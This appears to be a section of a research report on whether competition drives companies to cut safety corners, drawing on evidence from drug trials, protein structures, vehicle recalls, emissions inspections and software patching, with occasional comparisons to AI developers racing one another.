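Drug development shows how companies behave over years of rivalry with billions of dollars at stake, whereas games and sports can isolate a single choice. Before selling a new drug in the United States, a company has to test it on people in three phases. In Phase I, the company looks mainly for dangerous effects. In Phase II, it tests whether the drug works in a few hundred patients, and in Phase III it follows thousands of patients for longer. It then sends the results to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether to approve the drug for a particular disease.

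A 2007 law also requires companies to post the results of Phase II and III trials on a public website, ClinicalTrials.gov, usually within a year of finishing. Until 2017, the requirement applied only to trials of products the FDA had already approved.

### How close drug races are

Several companies are often testing the same kind of drug at once. The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development examined 40 drug classes, which are groups of drugs that work in the same way. When the FDA approved the first drug in a class, 90% of the later drugs had already reached at least Phase I, according to Applied Clinical Trials' *Tufts CSDD says drug companies are in competitive development races* (2015). The first drug approved had often started later than its competitors.

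The 90% figure covers classes whose first drug won approval between 2005 and 2011. Mezher (2015), in *Competition Quickly Follows First-In-Class Approvals*, gives 66% for 1998 to 2011. Part of the difference may arise because slow followers had less time to appear in the later classes. If the first drug won approval in 2010, a rival that began human testing afterwards would probably not have reached the market by 2014, the last year for which the Tufts centre counted products. DiMasi and Faden (2011) disclose in *Competitiveness in follow-on drug R&D* that the centre gets some of its funding from drug companies.

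A rival in Phase I may still be years behind. In the 2005–2011 classes, only 57% of the later drugs had reached Phase III when the first drug in their class was approved. Half of the second drugs arrived more than 2.3 years after the first, which is a long gap by the standards of AI companies.

Winning narrowly may also be worth little. McKinsey's *Pharma's first-to-market advantage* reports a fairly large advantage from a lead of three years or more, but none from a lead of a year or less. Later drugs did better than the first in more than half of the classes it examined. By Dafoe's definition, two companies six months apart would be under little pressure near the end of the race, because a few months would hardly change what either earned. The pressure may be greater earlier, when neither knows how large the final gap will be.

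### Fewer published results after a rival's approval

The main result of *Information Disclosure and Competitive Dynamics* (Kao, 2025) is that drug companies become 13% less likely to report trial results after the FDA approves a competitor's drug. An earlier version, *Information Disclosure in the Presence of Competition* (Kao, 2022), reports the same figure and covers Phase II and III trials that began between 2007 and 2019.

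In the 2022 version, Kao first compared diseases with different numbers of competing trials. Where there were 10% more competing trials, results were 3.5% less likely to appear within two years. But the link was nearly as strong for publicly funded trials (coefficient −0.06) as for privately funded ones (−0.08). Public bodies have no sales to protect, so that motive probably doesn't explain most of the link.

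For a better test, Kao used the dates on which the FDA approved drugs under priority review, which it gives to drugs that promise a significant improvement. These reviews take 226 days on average, but the time varies enough that rivals can't predict the date of a decision. Kao compared companies' trials that began after such an approval with trials for diseases that had not yet had one. Before the approvals, reporting had followed similar trends in both groups. The approval lowered the chance of results appearing within two years by 5.3 percentage points, from a base of 41%, and companies that posted their results took longer to do so.

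When a rival's drug is approved, the rival either wins the race to be first or becomes a new competitor to an established seller. Neither outcome makes the race closer, so Kao's result shows how companies respond when a strong rival arrives, not how they behave when they are closely matched.

Companies withheld trial results for drugs that went on to the next stage as well as for those they abandoned, so they were not just hiding failures. Published results can show a rival which side effects to look for or which diseases to try next. They can also weaken a later patent application, because a patent must cover something new. Kao found that companies in competitive markets delayed reporting to protect later patents.

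After a rival's approval, companies were also slightly less likely to assign patients to treatments at random, or to keep both patients and doctors from knowing who received which treatment. These precautions make it harder for wishful thinking to affect the result. The share of randomized trials fell by about 1.5 percentage points from 92%. UCLA Anderson Review's *Mandated Disclosure of Clinical Trials Ignored* describes such designs as "much less likely" in highly competitive markets, which overstates the change, although the share of trials without randomization did rise by nearly a fifth. Kao can't rule out that competition for patients made randomized trials harder to run, but the result holds when the analysis accounts for the number of patients.

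Companies risked little by withholding results because the FDA rarely enforced the rule. The law allows fines of $10,000 a day, but HEC Paris notes that companies paid none in the first seven years. According to UCLA Anderson Review, the FDA could eventually have imposed at least $37 billion in fines but had collected nothing. Patel (2021) calls the decision to publish a prisoner's dilemma, since a company gains most when its rivals publish and it does not. Commercial secrecy is only part of the problem, because sponsors outside industry disclose results less often. *Commitments by the biopharmaceutical industry to clinical trial transparency* compared 29,377 trials and found disclosure rates of 74% for industry sponsors and 46% for others.

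### Faster posting with rewritten objectives

Rathee, Malik and Salandra found in *Timing, modifications, and tenor of firms' mandatory R&D disclosures* (2025) that companies posted results sooner when competition was more intense. Companies posted 47 days earlier when competition was one standard deviation higher, a typical amount of variation between markets, according to Clinical Insider's *Competition shapes how sponsors comply with trial disclosure rules* (2025).

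The same companies made more extensive changes to their stated research objectives, even after posting results, such as adding new main outcomes or changing when and how they measured existing ones. They also linked their results to scientific papers with a more positive tone. Some changes to objectives are legitimate, but choosing an outcome afterwards can make a useless drug look better. If a trial measures ten unrelated outcomes and each has a 5% chance of showing a false benefit, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will. The company could then make that outcome its main objective and report a success.

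The studies probably disagree about timing partly because the companies' legal duties differed. Kao treats disclosure as largely voluntary, while Rathee and colleagues studied companies that had to post their results. University of Bath's *Navigating competition in pharmaceutical R&D disclosures* draws the same contrast with earlier research. A company with no duty to post can keep its results from rivals indefinitely, but one that must post eventually may prefer to do so early, perhaps to signal its dominance to competitors, as Rotterdam School of Management (2025) suggests. Weak enforcement makes this explanation less certain, because companies could also ignore the duty.

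The studies' results may also differ partly because they count different trials. Suppose three companies would post their results after 300, 400 and 800 days. If competition leads the slowest not to post at all, the average falls from 500 days to 350, although neither of the other two has become faster. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Kao found longer delays even among trials that did report. The choice between counting rival approvals and counting rival trials doesn't resolve the difference either, since Kao found delays with both measures.

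The studies agree more on the quality of public information than on its timing. Companies facing competition either publish less or control what they publish more tightly. Posting results sooner is therefore a poor sign of openness unless outsiders can also compare those results with the original plan.

### Vioxx and Celebrex

Rivalry can give a company a reason to hide a product's dangers. Years before Merck withdrew its painkiller Vioxx in 2004, it had trial results showing that the drug increased the risk of heart attacks. According to Kao, Merck held the results back because it feared an unfavourable comparison with Celebrex, Pfizer's competing drug. By the time of the withdrawal, Vioxx had about 80 million users and annual sales of $2.5 billion.

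Customers in this market cared about safety and could switch from Merck to a close competitor. Those are two of the conditions under which competition should reward a safer product. But Merck controlled the information customers needed to compare the products, so competition also gave it a reason to withhold that information.

Pfizer also missed out on useful information. After Merck withdrew Vioxx, Pfizer stopped its existing Celebrex trials and focused on checking whether Celebrex was safe. It could have started those checks sooner if Merck had published what it knew.

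One scandal can't show how often this happens, or what Merck would have done without competition from Celebrex. A company earning $2.5 billion a year from a drug has a reason to hide a heart risk even when it has no rivals.

### Whether drug companies race at all

Companies can work on the same kind of drug without responding to each other. In *Racing to Invest?* (1994), Cockburn and Henderson studied research programmes at ten large drug companies. If the companies were racing, changes in one company's spending should have affected what its rivals spent. Cockburn and Henderson found only a weak link after allowing for scientific opportunities that attracted every company at once. A company's research also tended to be more productive when its rivals' research went well, which suggests the companies were learning from each other.

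Rivals in the Tufts figures may be close because a discovery in a university laboratory gave them all the same idea, and each may then have developed its drug at its own pace. A small gap between them would not by itself be evidence of pressure to cut corners.

Some evidence also supports the second prediction, that competition encourages investment. A company with no competitor may hold back an improved drug because it would mostly take sales from the company's existing one. *Competition and New Product Introductions* (2024) describes how companies delay such products until cheap generic copies threaten the old drug. In Thakor and Lo's model, from *Competition and R&D Financing Decisions* (2015), drug companies invest more in research as competition increases.

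The response also depends on how strong the rival is. *Corporate R&D Investments Following Competitors' Voluntary Disclosures* (2024) starts from the idea that news of a competitor's progress can encourage or deter a company, and finds that some disclosures deter investment in the same field. The deterred companies resemble the laggard in Aghion and colleagues' model, which invests less when catching up becomes less worthwhile. But these studies measure how much research companies do or when they launch a product, not how carefully they test it.

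### Rushed protein structures

Structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules, gives a more direct measure of care. To find a protein's shape, a scientist grows crystals of it, exposes them to X-rays and fits a model of its atoms to the resulting pattern. Spending more time on the crystals and the model usually produces a more accurate result. Scientists upload their models to the Protein Data Bank, a public archive.

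Hill and Stein (2025), in *Race to the Bottom*, combined three of the archive's quality scores into one index. The scores measure how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data the scientist set aside, and how many of the model's angles are implausible. The archive calculates or checks these scores, so scientists can't exaggerate them.

In Hill and Stein's theory, a scientist gets more credit for finishing first but produces better work by taking longer. Neither scientist can see the other's progress. Suppose a rival is certainly working on the same protein and began at some unknown time up to a year before or after the scientist. If both plan to work for the same length of time, spending another month reduces the scientist's chance of finishing first by about 4 percentage points. If the rival began within three months of the scientist, the same delay reduces it by about 17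 points. Taking more care therefore hurts a scientist's chance of finishing first more when competition is close, even when nobody knows who is ahead.

The reward for winning can be modest. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams that lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish their work, although the winners' papers received more attention.

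Scientists keep their projects secret, so Hill and Stein could not observe how much competition each scientist expected. Instead, they predicted how often other scientists would cite each project's result, using facts available before the work began, such as the type of protein and the number of earlier papers about it. They called this prediction the project's potential. High-potential proteins should attract more competitors because solving their structures brings more credit.

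Hill and Stein compared proteins at the 90th percentile of this ranking with proteins at the 10th. The high-potential proteins were about 4 percentage points more likely to be part of a race, compared with a base rate of 6%. Scientists finished them about two and a half months sooner, compared with a typical time of 1.8 years, and their models were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality follows a bell curve, that drop would move an average model into roughly the bottom quarter.

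The recorded races can't explain a difference that large. If they were the only cause, going from no chance of a race to certainty of one would have to lower quality by more than 17 standard deviations. Hill and Stein count a race only when the losing team uploaded its model before the winner's became public, so their measure misses rivals who gave up before uploading and scientists who hurried because they feared a competitor who did not exist. Something else about important proteins could also make the models worse.

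Large proteins are harder to model, but allowing for protein size reduces the quality gap by only about 10%. The quality gap also remains when Hill and Stein compare projects led by the same scientist, though it falls to about 0.5 standard deviations. In that comparison, the difference in working time is no longer statistically significant.

Structural-genomics groups, publicly funded scientists who try to map a wide range of proteins, offer a more useful comparison. They have less to gain from being first, and they publish papers on only 19% of their structures, compared with 83% for other scientists. The quality of their work falls less steeply as a protein's potential rises, and they spend slightly more time on high-potential proteins, whereas other scientists spend less. This supports the idea that racing causes part of the fall in quality.

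These groups also show that speed is an unreliable sign of how careful the work was. They upload their models after an average of 0.6 years, compared with 1.7 for other scientists, but their models are better on average. They work on somewhat simpler proteins and often don't write a paper to go with the model, which may explain some of their speed.

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment with researchers in several fields, varying how competitive a project seemed. Those who believed a project was very competitive chose to work faster and do fewer quality checks. Researchers may behave differently in a laboratory than they say they would in a survey, but because the level of competition was varied at random, this result can't be explained by important projects being harder.

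Later teams recover most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again, but this usually requires a new experiment, which costs about $120,000. Hill and Stein estimate that such work has cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion since 1971. The estimate does not include harm from decisions that other scientists based on poor models in the meantime.

### What an approval test changes

A drug company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, whereas a scientist can upload a rushed protein model. Askell and colleagues thought regulation was one of the main reasons drug companies don't race to the bottom, and Kao's results partly support that view. Kao found no significant change in a drug's chance of advancing to the next phase or winning approval after a rival's approval. Companies cut back more on posting results, which the FDA did little to enforce, than on randomization,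 which it expects when it assesses a drug. However, advancing to the next phase is only a rough measure of quality, since a company may abandon a good drug for commercial reasons.

An approval test prevents anyone from gaining an advantage by testing too little. If a regulator blocked untested systems in the earlier example of two developers a month apart, both would have to test and would end up better off. Neither would have to trust the other, and the leader would stay a month ahead.

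A minimum standard can also encourage safety above the minimum. In Armstrong and colleagues' model with the highest level of enmity, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.2. If a regulator prevents every team from going below 0.5, the leader can choose 0.7, since its rival would have to drop below 0.5 to overtake it. Teams that are level choose 0.5 instead of zero. A close race is still less safe than one with a clear leader, but the minimum limits how dangerous it can become.

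Companies can still compete on speed without weakening the test. Priority review, for example, gives a promising drug a faster decision, but the company must supply the same level of evidence on safety and effectiveness.

This works only for harms that the test can detect. If a drug causes a serious reaction in one of every 10,000 patients, there is a 74% chance that none of the 3,000 people who take it in a trial will have that reaction. Companies may discover such dangers only after approval, when they often have no duty to send the results of further trials to the FDA. Merck's conduct over Vioxx shows why testing before sale is not enough if a company can conceal what it learns later.

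Rules that make testing more open can also reduce the number of products. Hsu, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that drugs developed under a duty to report trial results were safer but fewer, according to NEOMA, a French business school. They estimated that the missing drugs could have given patients 7.6 million more years of healthy life. Whether a stricter rule helps the public therefore depends on both the harm it avoids and the value of the products it prevents.

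The minimum standard can also fall for every company at once. According to *Food and Drug Administration novel drug decisions in 2017*, recent drug approvals have relied on fewer main trials and less rigorous designs than earlier ones. A shared standard stops one company from gaining by testing less than the regulator requires, but the regulator can still lower the requirement.

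## Car recalls, crash ratings and emissions inspections

An approval test can keep a dangerous product off the market, but some faults appear only after people start using a product that passed. The maker may then have to recall it, which for a carmaker usually means repairing cars it has already sold. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has records of vehicle recalls going back to 1966. Researchers might use these records to check whether competition leads companies to cut corners.

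Recalls are hard to interpret because each one shows both that a defect reached customers and that somebody decided to fix it. In *Product Recall*, a review of marketing research, Astvansh, Antia and Tellis write that a recall can be a sign of low quality, an act of responsibility or a disclosure of bad news.

A carmaker's recalls can rise because its cars have more dangerous defects or because it issues recalls for a larger share of them. Suppose a carmaker has 10 dangerous defects in its cars and issues recalls for five of them. After a rival catches up, it issues recalls for six. It may have become more careless, with 12 defects, and still be issuing recalls for half of them, which leaves six defects on the road. Or it may have become more careful, with eight defects, and be issuing recalls for three-quarters of them, which leaves two.

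Companies have resisted recalls. In 1983, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that General Motors was trying to avoid one by persuading the government that a car wasn't dangerous if its rear wheel and axle fell off (cited in Kalaignanam, Kushwaha and Eilert, 2013, *The Impact of Product Recalls on Future Product Reliability and Future Accidents*). In 2014, GM's chief executive, Mary Barra, told Congress that she couldn't explain why the company had taken so long to announce a defect in its ignition switches. Astvansh, Ball and Josefy (2022) attribute such reluctance to the bad publicity and lost sales that recalls can bring.

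There is little direct evidence on whether close competition makes carmakers issue more or fewer recalls. Marketing researchers have studied cars more than most products, but Astvansh, Antia and Tellis take their example of competition causing recalls from the drug industry.

### Serious and minor drug recalls

That example is *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018). It reduces the measurement problem by separating recalls a company can hardly avoid from those it can avoid. It covers 939 recalls by 64 firms between 2002 and 2014, according to *Extreme price competition in pharmaceutical industry may put patients at serious health risk* (Roddel, 2018).

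Firms facing more competition had more recalls for faults that can kill patients or cause them treatable harm, where managers have little choice about whether to recall. They had fewer recalls for minor faults, such as small labelling errors, where managers have more discretion. If competition had only made firms more open, or only made them more careless, both kinds of recall should have increased. The pattern is consistent with firms making more mistakes but disclosing fewer of them when they have a choice.

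The competition in this study comes largely from generic drugs. A generic manufacturer must show that its drug is equivalent to the original, but it has more freedom in how it makes the drug. For example, official guidelines require it to train its staff but don't specify how rigorous the training must be. Shah told Drug Discovery and Development that companies may save money by hiring less experienced workers, servicing machines less often or buying cheaper ingredients.

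Price competition between near-identical drugs is intense, but the study doesn't measure how far ahead any firm is. In an interview, *Pressure To Produce Cheaper Generics Linked to More Hazardous Drug Recalls* (2018), Ball says the study found that severe recalls rise with the share of generics a firm makes. Some other difference between generic companies and other drug companies, such as the age of their factories, could therefore explain part of this pattern.

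### Waiting for a rival to go first

The best evidence on carmakers concerns when they announce recalls. *Hiding in the Herd*, by Ujjal Mukherjee, Kaitlin Wowak and their co-authors, examined 3,117 car recalls over 48 years using a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event temporarily raises the chance of another. It found that 73% of recalls came in clusters. A typical cluster began after 16 days without a recall and lasted 34 days, with 7.6 more recalls following the first. That is about one recall every four days, compared with one every 5.6 days over the whole period.

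The first recall in a cluster cost its maker up to 67% more in stock market value than the recalls that followed. Ratchet+Wrench's *Study: Automakers Hold Recalls To Reduce Negative Attention* reports the 67% as if it applied to every cluster, but it is the maximum.

Suppose a carmaker would lose 50 million dollars in market value by announcing a recall first and 30 million by following a rival. If there is a 50% chance that a rival will go first within a month, waiting a month saves it 10 million on average. It will wait if the extra accidents and legal risk cost it less than that, even if the harm to drivers is far greater. If every carmaker with a defect reasons this way, none will announce a recall. Mukherjee and his co-authors also found that the penalty for going first grows with the time since the last cluster of recalls ended, so a quiet period may make going first even less attractive.

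Companies in Choi and colleagues' model of AI releases can get stuck in a similar way, each waiting for the other to release first. Their waiting delays a product that might be dangerous, whereas waiting to recall leaves dangerous products on the road.

Clusters could also form for innocent reasons. Several carmakers may have bought the same faulty part, or one company's recall may prompt others to check their own cars and fix them sooner. Measuring the delay would show whether carmakers were holding recalls back, but NHTSA doesn't require them to report when they first learned of a defect. Wowak argues in the University of Notre Dame's *Automakers delay recalls to minimize stock penalties* that NHTSA should require this, because carmakers would find it harder to wait for a rival's recall if they had to reveal the date.

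### Safer cars after a recall

Even if a recall reveals carelessness, it may lead the company to make safer cars. Kalaignanam and his co-authors tested this with 27 car makes sold in the United States between 1995 and 2011. They compared changes in the number of cars each make recalled with later changes in its reliability, recalls and injuries from vehicle faults. They measured reliability by the number of problems owners reported in the first 90 days.

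Car brands that recalled more cars had more reliable new cars the next year, and fewer injuries and recalls the year after that. The reliability figures covered all of a brand's new models, including those it hadn't recalled, so the improvement went beyond repairing faulty cars.

The effects were small for the size of the recalls. When the number of cars recalled rose by about four times a make's sales in the previous year, injuries later fell by 3.9 to 6.7 per million cars sold, from an average of about 70. The number of recalls fell by 0.3 to 0.4 a year, from an average of about seven.

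Brands with poor reputations improved after large recalls, while those with good reputations showed no significant improvement. Kalaignanam and colleagues suggest that a good reputation protects a brand from the consequences of a recall and so weakens its motive to improve. A comfortable technological lead might weaken that motive too, but the study doesn't measure rivalry, and a well-regarded brand isn't necessarily ahead of its competitors.

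These findings can support an optimistic view of competition. A recall does more damage when customers can easily switch to a rival, which gives companies more reason to fix the causes. But the same damage also gives them more reason to avoid issuing recalls, and the drug study and the clusters both suggest that companies avoid or postpone recalls when they can. Neither shows that carmakers build more defects into their cars when competition is close.

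### Inspectors who compete for customers

Emissions inspections give clearer evidence because researchers can compare how different stations treat similar cars. New York State requires regular tests of cars' pollution controls, which licensed private businesses carry out. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) studied 28 million tests conducted at 11,423 stations from 2007 to 2010.

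The state fixes the price of a test at about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere, so stations can't compete on price. Most drivers want to pass, and many stations also repair cars. A customer who comes back for repairs can be worth over $1,000 a year in gross profit, and drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year. Passing a dirty car therefore helps a station keep the customer, and the people who breathe the pollution have no say in where the driver goes.

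A station's pass rate rose by 0.07 to 0.09 percentage points for each additional rival within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks. Since 93% of cars already passed, one more rival led a station to pass roughly one in every 100 cars that would otherwise have failed. The first rival had about three times the average effect, and pass rates kept rising with each further rival, up to the fifth or sixth rival.

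Stations might cluster in neighbourhoods where people look after their cars better, so Bennett and colleagues allowed for each car's model, age and mileage and for the local area. Three further comparisons support their explanation:

- Stations that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars, didn't become more lenient when they had more neighbours. They had no customers to lose.
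- Competition had no significant effect on pass rates for luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations.
- Competition raised pass rates only for cars made before 2001, whose tests were easier to fake.

The last comparison is the most convincing. A mechanic can erase a car's record of faults, but this also resets several indicators that show whether the car's self-tests have run since. The rules let a car from 2000 or earlier pass with two of these indicators unset, and a newer car with only one. Each extra rival raised the pass rate by about 0.25 percentage points among the older cars, and by almost zero among the newer ones. Better-kept cars in busy neighbourhoods wouldn't explain such a sharp difference between model years.

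New stations responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. They had few regular customers, and 40% stopped testing within a year. In this they resemble a laggard that takes risks to catch up. With no rivals nearby, though, a new station's pass rate was almost one percentage point lower than an established station's. Bennett and colleagues say that new stations lead the race to the bottom, but by their estimates a new station became more lenient than an established one only when it had about five rivals nearby.

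Competition probably accounts for only a small part of the cheating. Earlier studies of an older kind of test, in California, Mexico and New York, estimated that 20% to 50% of cars that should fail passed fraudulently. The average New York station had 1.6 rivals nearby, and that much competition would lead it to pass only about 2% of the cars that would otherwise have failed.

The stations were breaking the rules to give customers what they wanted, not to save money on testing. Ball and his co-authors note that competition tends to improve quality when a regulator fixes the price, and that is what happened here if quality means what the customer values. Other inspectors face the same temptation. For example, Bennett and colleagues cite research showing that companies' bond ratings rose when a third agency began issuing them. A similar problem could arise if AI developers chose their own safety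 testers and the testers competed for their business.

### Crash ratings

Car buyers have more reason to want a strict test when it measures their own safety. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded US research body, introduced a test in which the driver's-side quarter of a car's front hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles an hour. Only two of the first 11 models tested earned the top rating. Carmakers then strengthened their designs, and top ratings became much more common.

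Car design might have improved without the rating. In 2016 the institute gathered better evidence by running the same test on the passenger side of seven small sport utility vehicles. All seven had the top rating for the driver's side, but only one protected a passenger well enough to earn it. General progress in design would have helped both sides, so the difference suggests that carmakers had responded to the rating. They may also have put the driver first because every car on the road has a driver. The institute began rating the passenger side the following year.

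A published score can therefore make rivals compete on safety, but they may improve only what it measures. For example, a carmaker can save weight and money by strengthening only the side of a car that is tested, without losing any points. The crash tests also don't show whether carmakers respond more when they are closely matched, because every carmaker faced the same new test at the same time.

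### Misconduct across US industries

The results of a study of one industry may depend on that industry's particular rules or customers. Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Do product market threats discipline corporate misconduct?*, looked for a general pattern among 8,427 listed US firms from 2000 to 2018. They counted violations of federal law and the penalties for them. Workplace safety made up 39.5% of the violations, and others involved pollution or fraud.

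The study's measure of competition compares the words a firm used to describe its products in its annual report with changes in the words its rivals used. It is high when rivals' products are becoming more like the firm's. This comes closer than a count of rivals to measuring whether a competitor is catching up, but it doesn't show which firm is ahead.

Firms facing more competition broke the law less often. In the third of the sample with the least competition, firms had at least one violation in 17% of years, compared with 7.4% in the third with the most. After allowing for differences such as size, profitability and industry, Chen and colleagues report that penalties were 31.5% lower when competition was one standard deviation higher. They multiplied the effect of one unit of competition by 3.55, the number of units in a standard deviation. Compounding the effect instead gives about 28%.

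Law-abiding firms might happen to work in competitive markets. To test for an effect of competition itself, Chen and colleagues used 36 large cuts in US import tariffs, each at least three times the usual cut for its industry. They compared firms in those industries with other firms over the three years before and after each cut. The two groups had followed similar trends before the cuts, but afterwards penalties fell by about 18.6% in the industries with tariff cuts, relative to the others. When they assigned imaginary tariff cuts to industries at random, they found no effect.

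Even so, they don't claim to have shown that competition caused the improvement, because governments don't cut tariffs at random. An earlier summary of the work, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?*, made a stronger claim, calling competition an effective deterrent.

Chen and colleagues think that competition makes misconduct more costly. Sales growth was weaker after a violation, especially at firms facing more competition. Share prices also fell further at the firms facing the most competition. Customers and workers can leave more easily when they have alternatives, and rivals may help them find out about the misconduct. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that firms under intense competition are more likely to publicise each other's wrongdoing.

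Like recalls, recorded violations include only the cases that someone detected and pursued. Injury rates are a useful check, and Chen and colleagues found fewer injuries per hour worked at firms facing more competition. They also report that these firms spent more on safety, but they didn't observe safety budgets. They estimated how much a firm of a given size and sales would normally spend per employee on overheads and counted anything above that as safety spending, though the extra money could just as well have gone to advertising.

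Another study of US injury rates reached the opposite conclusion. Mao used workplace injury data from 2002 to 2011 and found that competition from Chinese imports significantly increased injuries and reduced firms' revenue and investment in safety (described in Temple University, 2025). Heavy drinking also increased, especially among men, which Mao sees as a sign that stress and fear of losing their jobs made workers less careful.

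The kind of competition may explain part of the disagreement. Cheap imports reduce a firm's income, while a rival's new product may threaten a firm that still has money to respond. Mao found less harm to safety in firms whose products differed more from their competitors', which fits the argument that intense competition leaves a firm with less future profit to protect. But the tariff cuts that Chen and colleagues studied also let in cheaper imports, and penalties still fell. Both results could be true, because a firm can have more injuries without paying more in penalties if regulators miss the injuries or the firm broke no rules.

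Flammer's *Does product market competition foster corporate social responsibility?* also examines tariff cuts, in this case between 1992 and 2005. US firms responded by doing more social responsibility work, apparently to distinguish themselves from foreign rivals. Chen and colleagues found no such increase in their data. They think competition discourages firms from doing harm but doesn't encourage them to do good. If they are right, competition gives firms little reason to take precautions beyond what the law requires.

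### Who is harmed and who can see it

Crash ratings and emissions tests had opposite results although customers could see the outcome in both. Drivers want to survive a crash, but most don't suffer noticeably from the pollution of their own car. Whether competition rewards safety therefore depends on two questions:

| | Customers can tell which product is safer | Customers can't tell |
|---|---|---|
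| Customers bear the harm | Companies compete to be safer, as with crash protection | Companies can save money on safety, as some generic drug makers may do |
| Other people bear the harm | Companies compete to be lenient if leniency is useful to customers, as with emissions tests | Competition gives companies no reason to be careful |

A heavier car may protect the people inside it but be more dangerous to everyone else on the road, so buyers who compare crash ratings reward carmakers for only part of what makes a car safe.

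Publishing more information helps when the people reading it are the ones at risk. If New York published every station's pass rate, drivers of dirty cars could use the list to find the most lenient station, though a regulator could also use it to decide which stations to investigate. Workers, neighbours and investors can also punish a company for harm that its customers would ignore, which may be why Chen and colleagues found fewer environmental violations where competition was stronger.

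When customers want leniency, a stricter test can work better than more information. New York's inspection stations faced the same rivals whether they tested a car from 2000 or one from 2001, but the test allowed two unset indicators on the older car and only one on the newer car. The stricter limit removed almost all of the effect of competition.

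## Software released early and patched later

A software company can write one correction, called a patch, and send it to every customer at almost no extra cost, whereas a carmaker has to repair each car it recalls. Patching can therefore replace some of the testing before release, and a company that releases a faulty program may be planning to fix it later rather than neglecting it.

In *Sell First, Fix Later*, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) model a company that can release its software earlier, with more bugs, if it invests more in patching. The cost of a patch doesn't depend on how many copies the company has sold, so patching is more worthwhile in a larger market.

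### Three months of testing or one

Suppose a program contains 80 bugs, and each month of testing removes half of those that remain. Each month of delay costs the company 15 points in lost sales. Each bug left at release costs it 2 points in refunds and lost reputation, or 0.5 if the company later fixes the bug. A repair team costs 20 points. The last column shows what happens if a close rival raises the cost of delay to 25 points a month.

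| Months of testing | Bugs at release | Total cost without patching | Total cost with patching | With patching and a close rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 160 | 60 | 60 |
| 1 | 40 | 95 | 55 | 65 |
| 2 | 20 | 70 | 60 | 80 |
| 3 | 10 | 65 | 70 | 100 |
| 4 | 5 | 70 | 82.5 | 122.5 |

Without patching, the company tests for three months and releases the program with 10 bugs. With patching, it tests for one month and releases it with 40. The bugs do 20 points of damage in both cases. If customers' losses are proportional to the company's, customers are no worse off and get the program two months sooner.

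In a market half the size, every cost except the repair team's would halve. Patching would save 15 points, which is less than the team costs, so the company would return to three months of testing. If repairs cost a fixed amount per copy, as they roughly do for cars, market size would make no difference. The 2006 version of *Sell First, Fix Later* draws this contrast with physical goods. It also finds that a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a comparable monopolist selling physical goods, but invests more in support afterwards.

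In the same model, a software monopolist tests for longer than would be best for society, so it releases its product later and with fewer bugs. This is probably because customers keep part of the benefit of an earlier release, and the monopolist ignores that part. The result might not hold if the bugs also hurt people who never used the program.

Early release also makes bugs cheaper to find because customers report them, but customers have to run into the bugs first. August and Niculescu (2013) quote Microsoft's claim that customer reports helped it remove more than half of all errors in Office XP with one later update.

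### More bugs and faster repairs

When Arora and colleagues add a second company to their model, the company with the more valuable product releases it earlier than a monopolist would. The product has more bugs at first, but the company invests more in patching it.

In the example too, a company with a close rival releases the program immediately, with all 80 bugs. Patching also becomes more valuable, saving 50 points instead of 30 before subtracting the cost of the team. Rivalry can therefore make a product worse at release while giving its maker more reason to fix it.

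Faster repair may not make up for the extra bugs. In the example, the damage doubles from 20 points to 40 when the rival appears. To keep it at 20, the company would have to halve the damage from each bug, perhaps by patching twice as fast. So a study that measures only repair times can't show whether rivalry made customers safer.

### When rivals have the same flaw

Most of the evidence on repair times concerns vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let an attacker misuse a program. Several companies' products can contain the same vulnerability. *Competition and Patching of Security Vulnerabilities* (Nandkumar, Arora and colleagues, 2010) estimates how competition affects the time companies take to release a patch by comparing flaws shared by different numbers of companies. Its data cover many kinds of software from 2000 to 2003.

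They counted companies that sold competing products separately from those that sold something else. Companies patched faster when they shared a flaw with either group. An earlier version of the work, Arora, Forman and colleagues (2005), in *Competitive and Strategic Effects in the Timing of Patch Release*, estimated the size of two effects:

- Competition brought patches forward by 52 days on average, because customers compare companies that sell similar products and penalize the slow ones.
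- The threat of disclosure brought them forward by about 24 days. When one company releases a patch, it reveals the flaw to attackers, who can use it against products that still have it. The first company to patch doesn't have to be a competitor.

The 2005 version also found that companies with 10% higher sales of a product patched it about 2.5 days sooner. This fits the idea that patching is more worthwhile in a large market.

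Disclosure by a rival has the opposite effect on carmakers, which can gain by letting another company announce a recall first. But a software company that waits for a rival to release a patch first leaves its own customers exposed.

These results support the idea that rivalry speeds up repair, but they don't show how many flaws the companies released. They are also about how many companies shared a flaw, not how close those companies were in technology or sales.

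### Patches for web browsers

Jo (2017), in *The effect of competition intensity on software security*, found the opposite effect in the web browser market. The study covered 586 vulnerabilities that browser makers learned of and patched between 2007 and 2016, about three-quarters of them in Microsoft's Internet Explorer. Patches took 100 days on average. With one fewer competitor in the market, they took about five days less.

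Browsers are free, so their makers compete on quality and earn money from the searches their users make. In Jo's model, users care only about security, and each of n equal companies chooses a security level of

s = √((1 − B) × (n − 1)/n² × a/φ),

where B is the share of users who never switch browsers, a is the revenue from each user, and φ (phi) measures the cost of security. If everyone is willing to switch and a and φ are both 1, security is zero with one company, 0.50 with two, 0.43 with four and 0.33 with eight. A monopolist spends nothing on security because its users have nowhere else to go. Beyond two companies, each extra rival leaves less of the market for any one company to win. If half of all users never switch, security falls by 29% whatever the number of companies.

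In the model, two evenly matched rivals invest more in security than a monopolist does, which supports the second prediction in one respect. But the model assumes that users who are willing to switch can see how secure each browser is.

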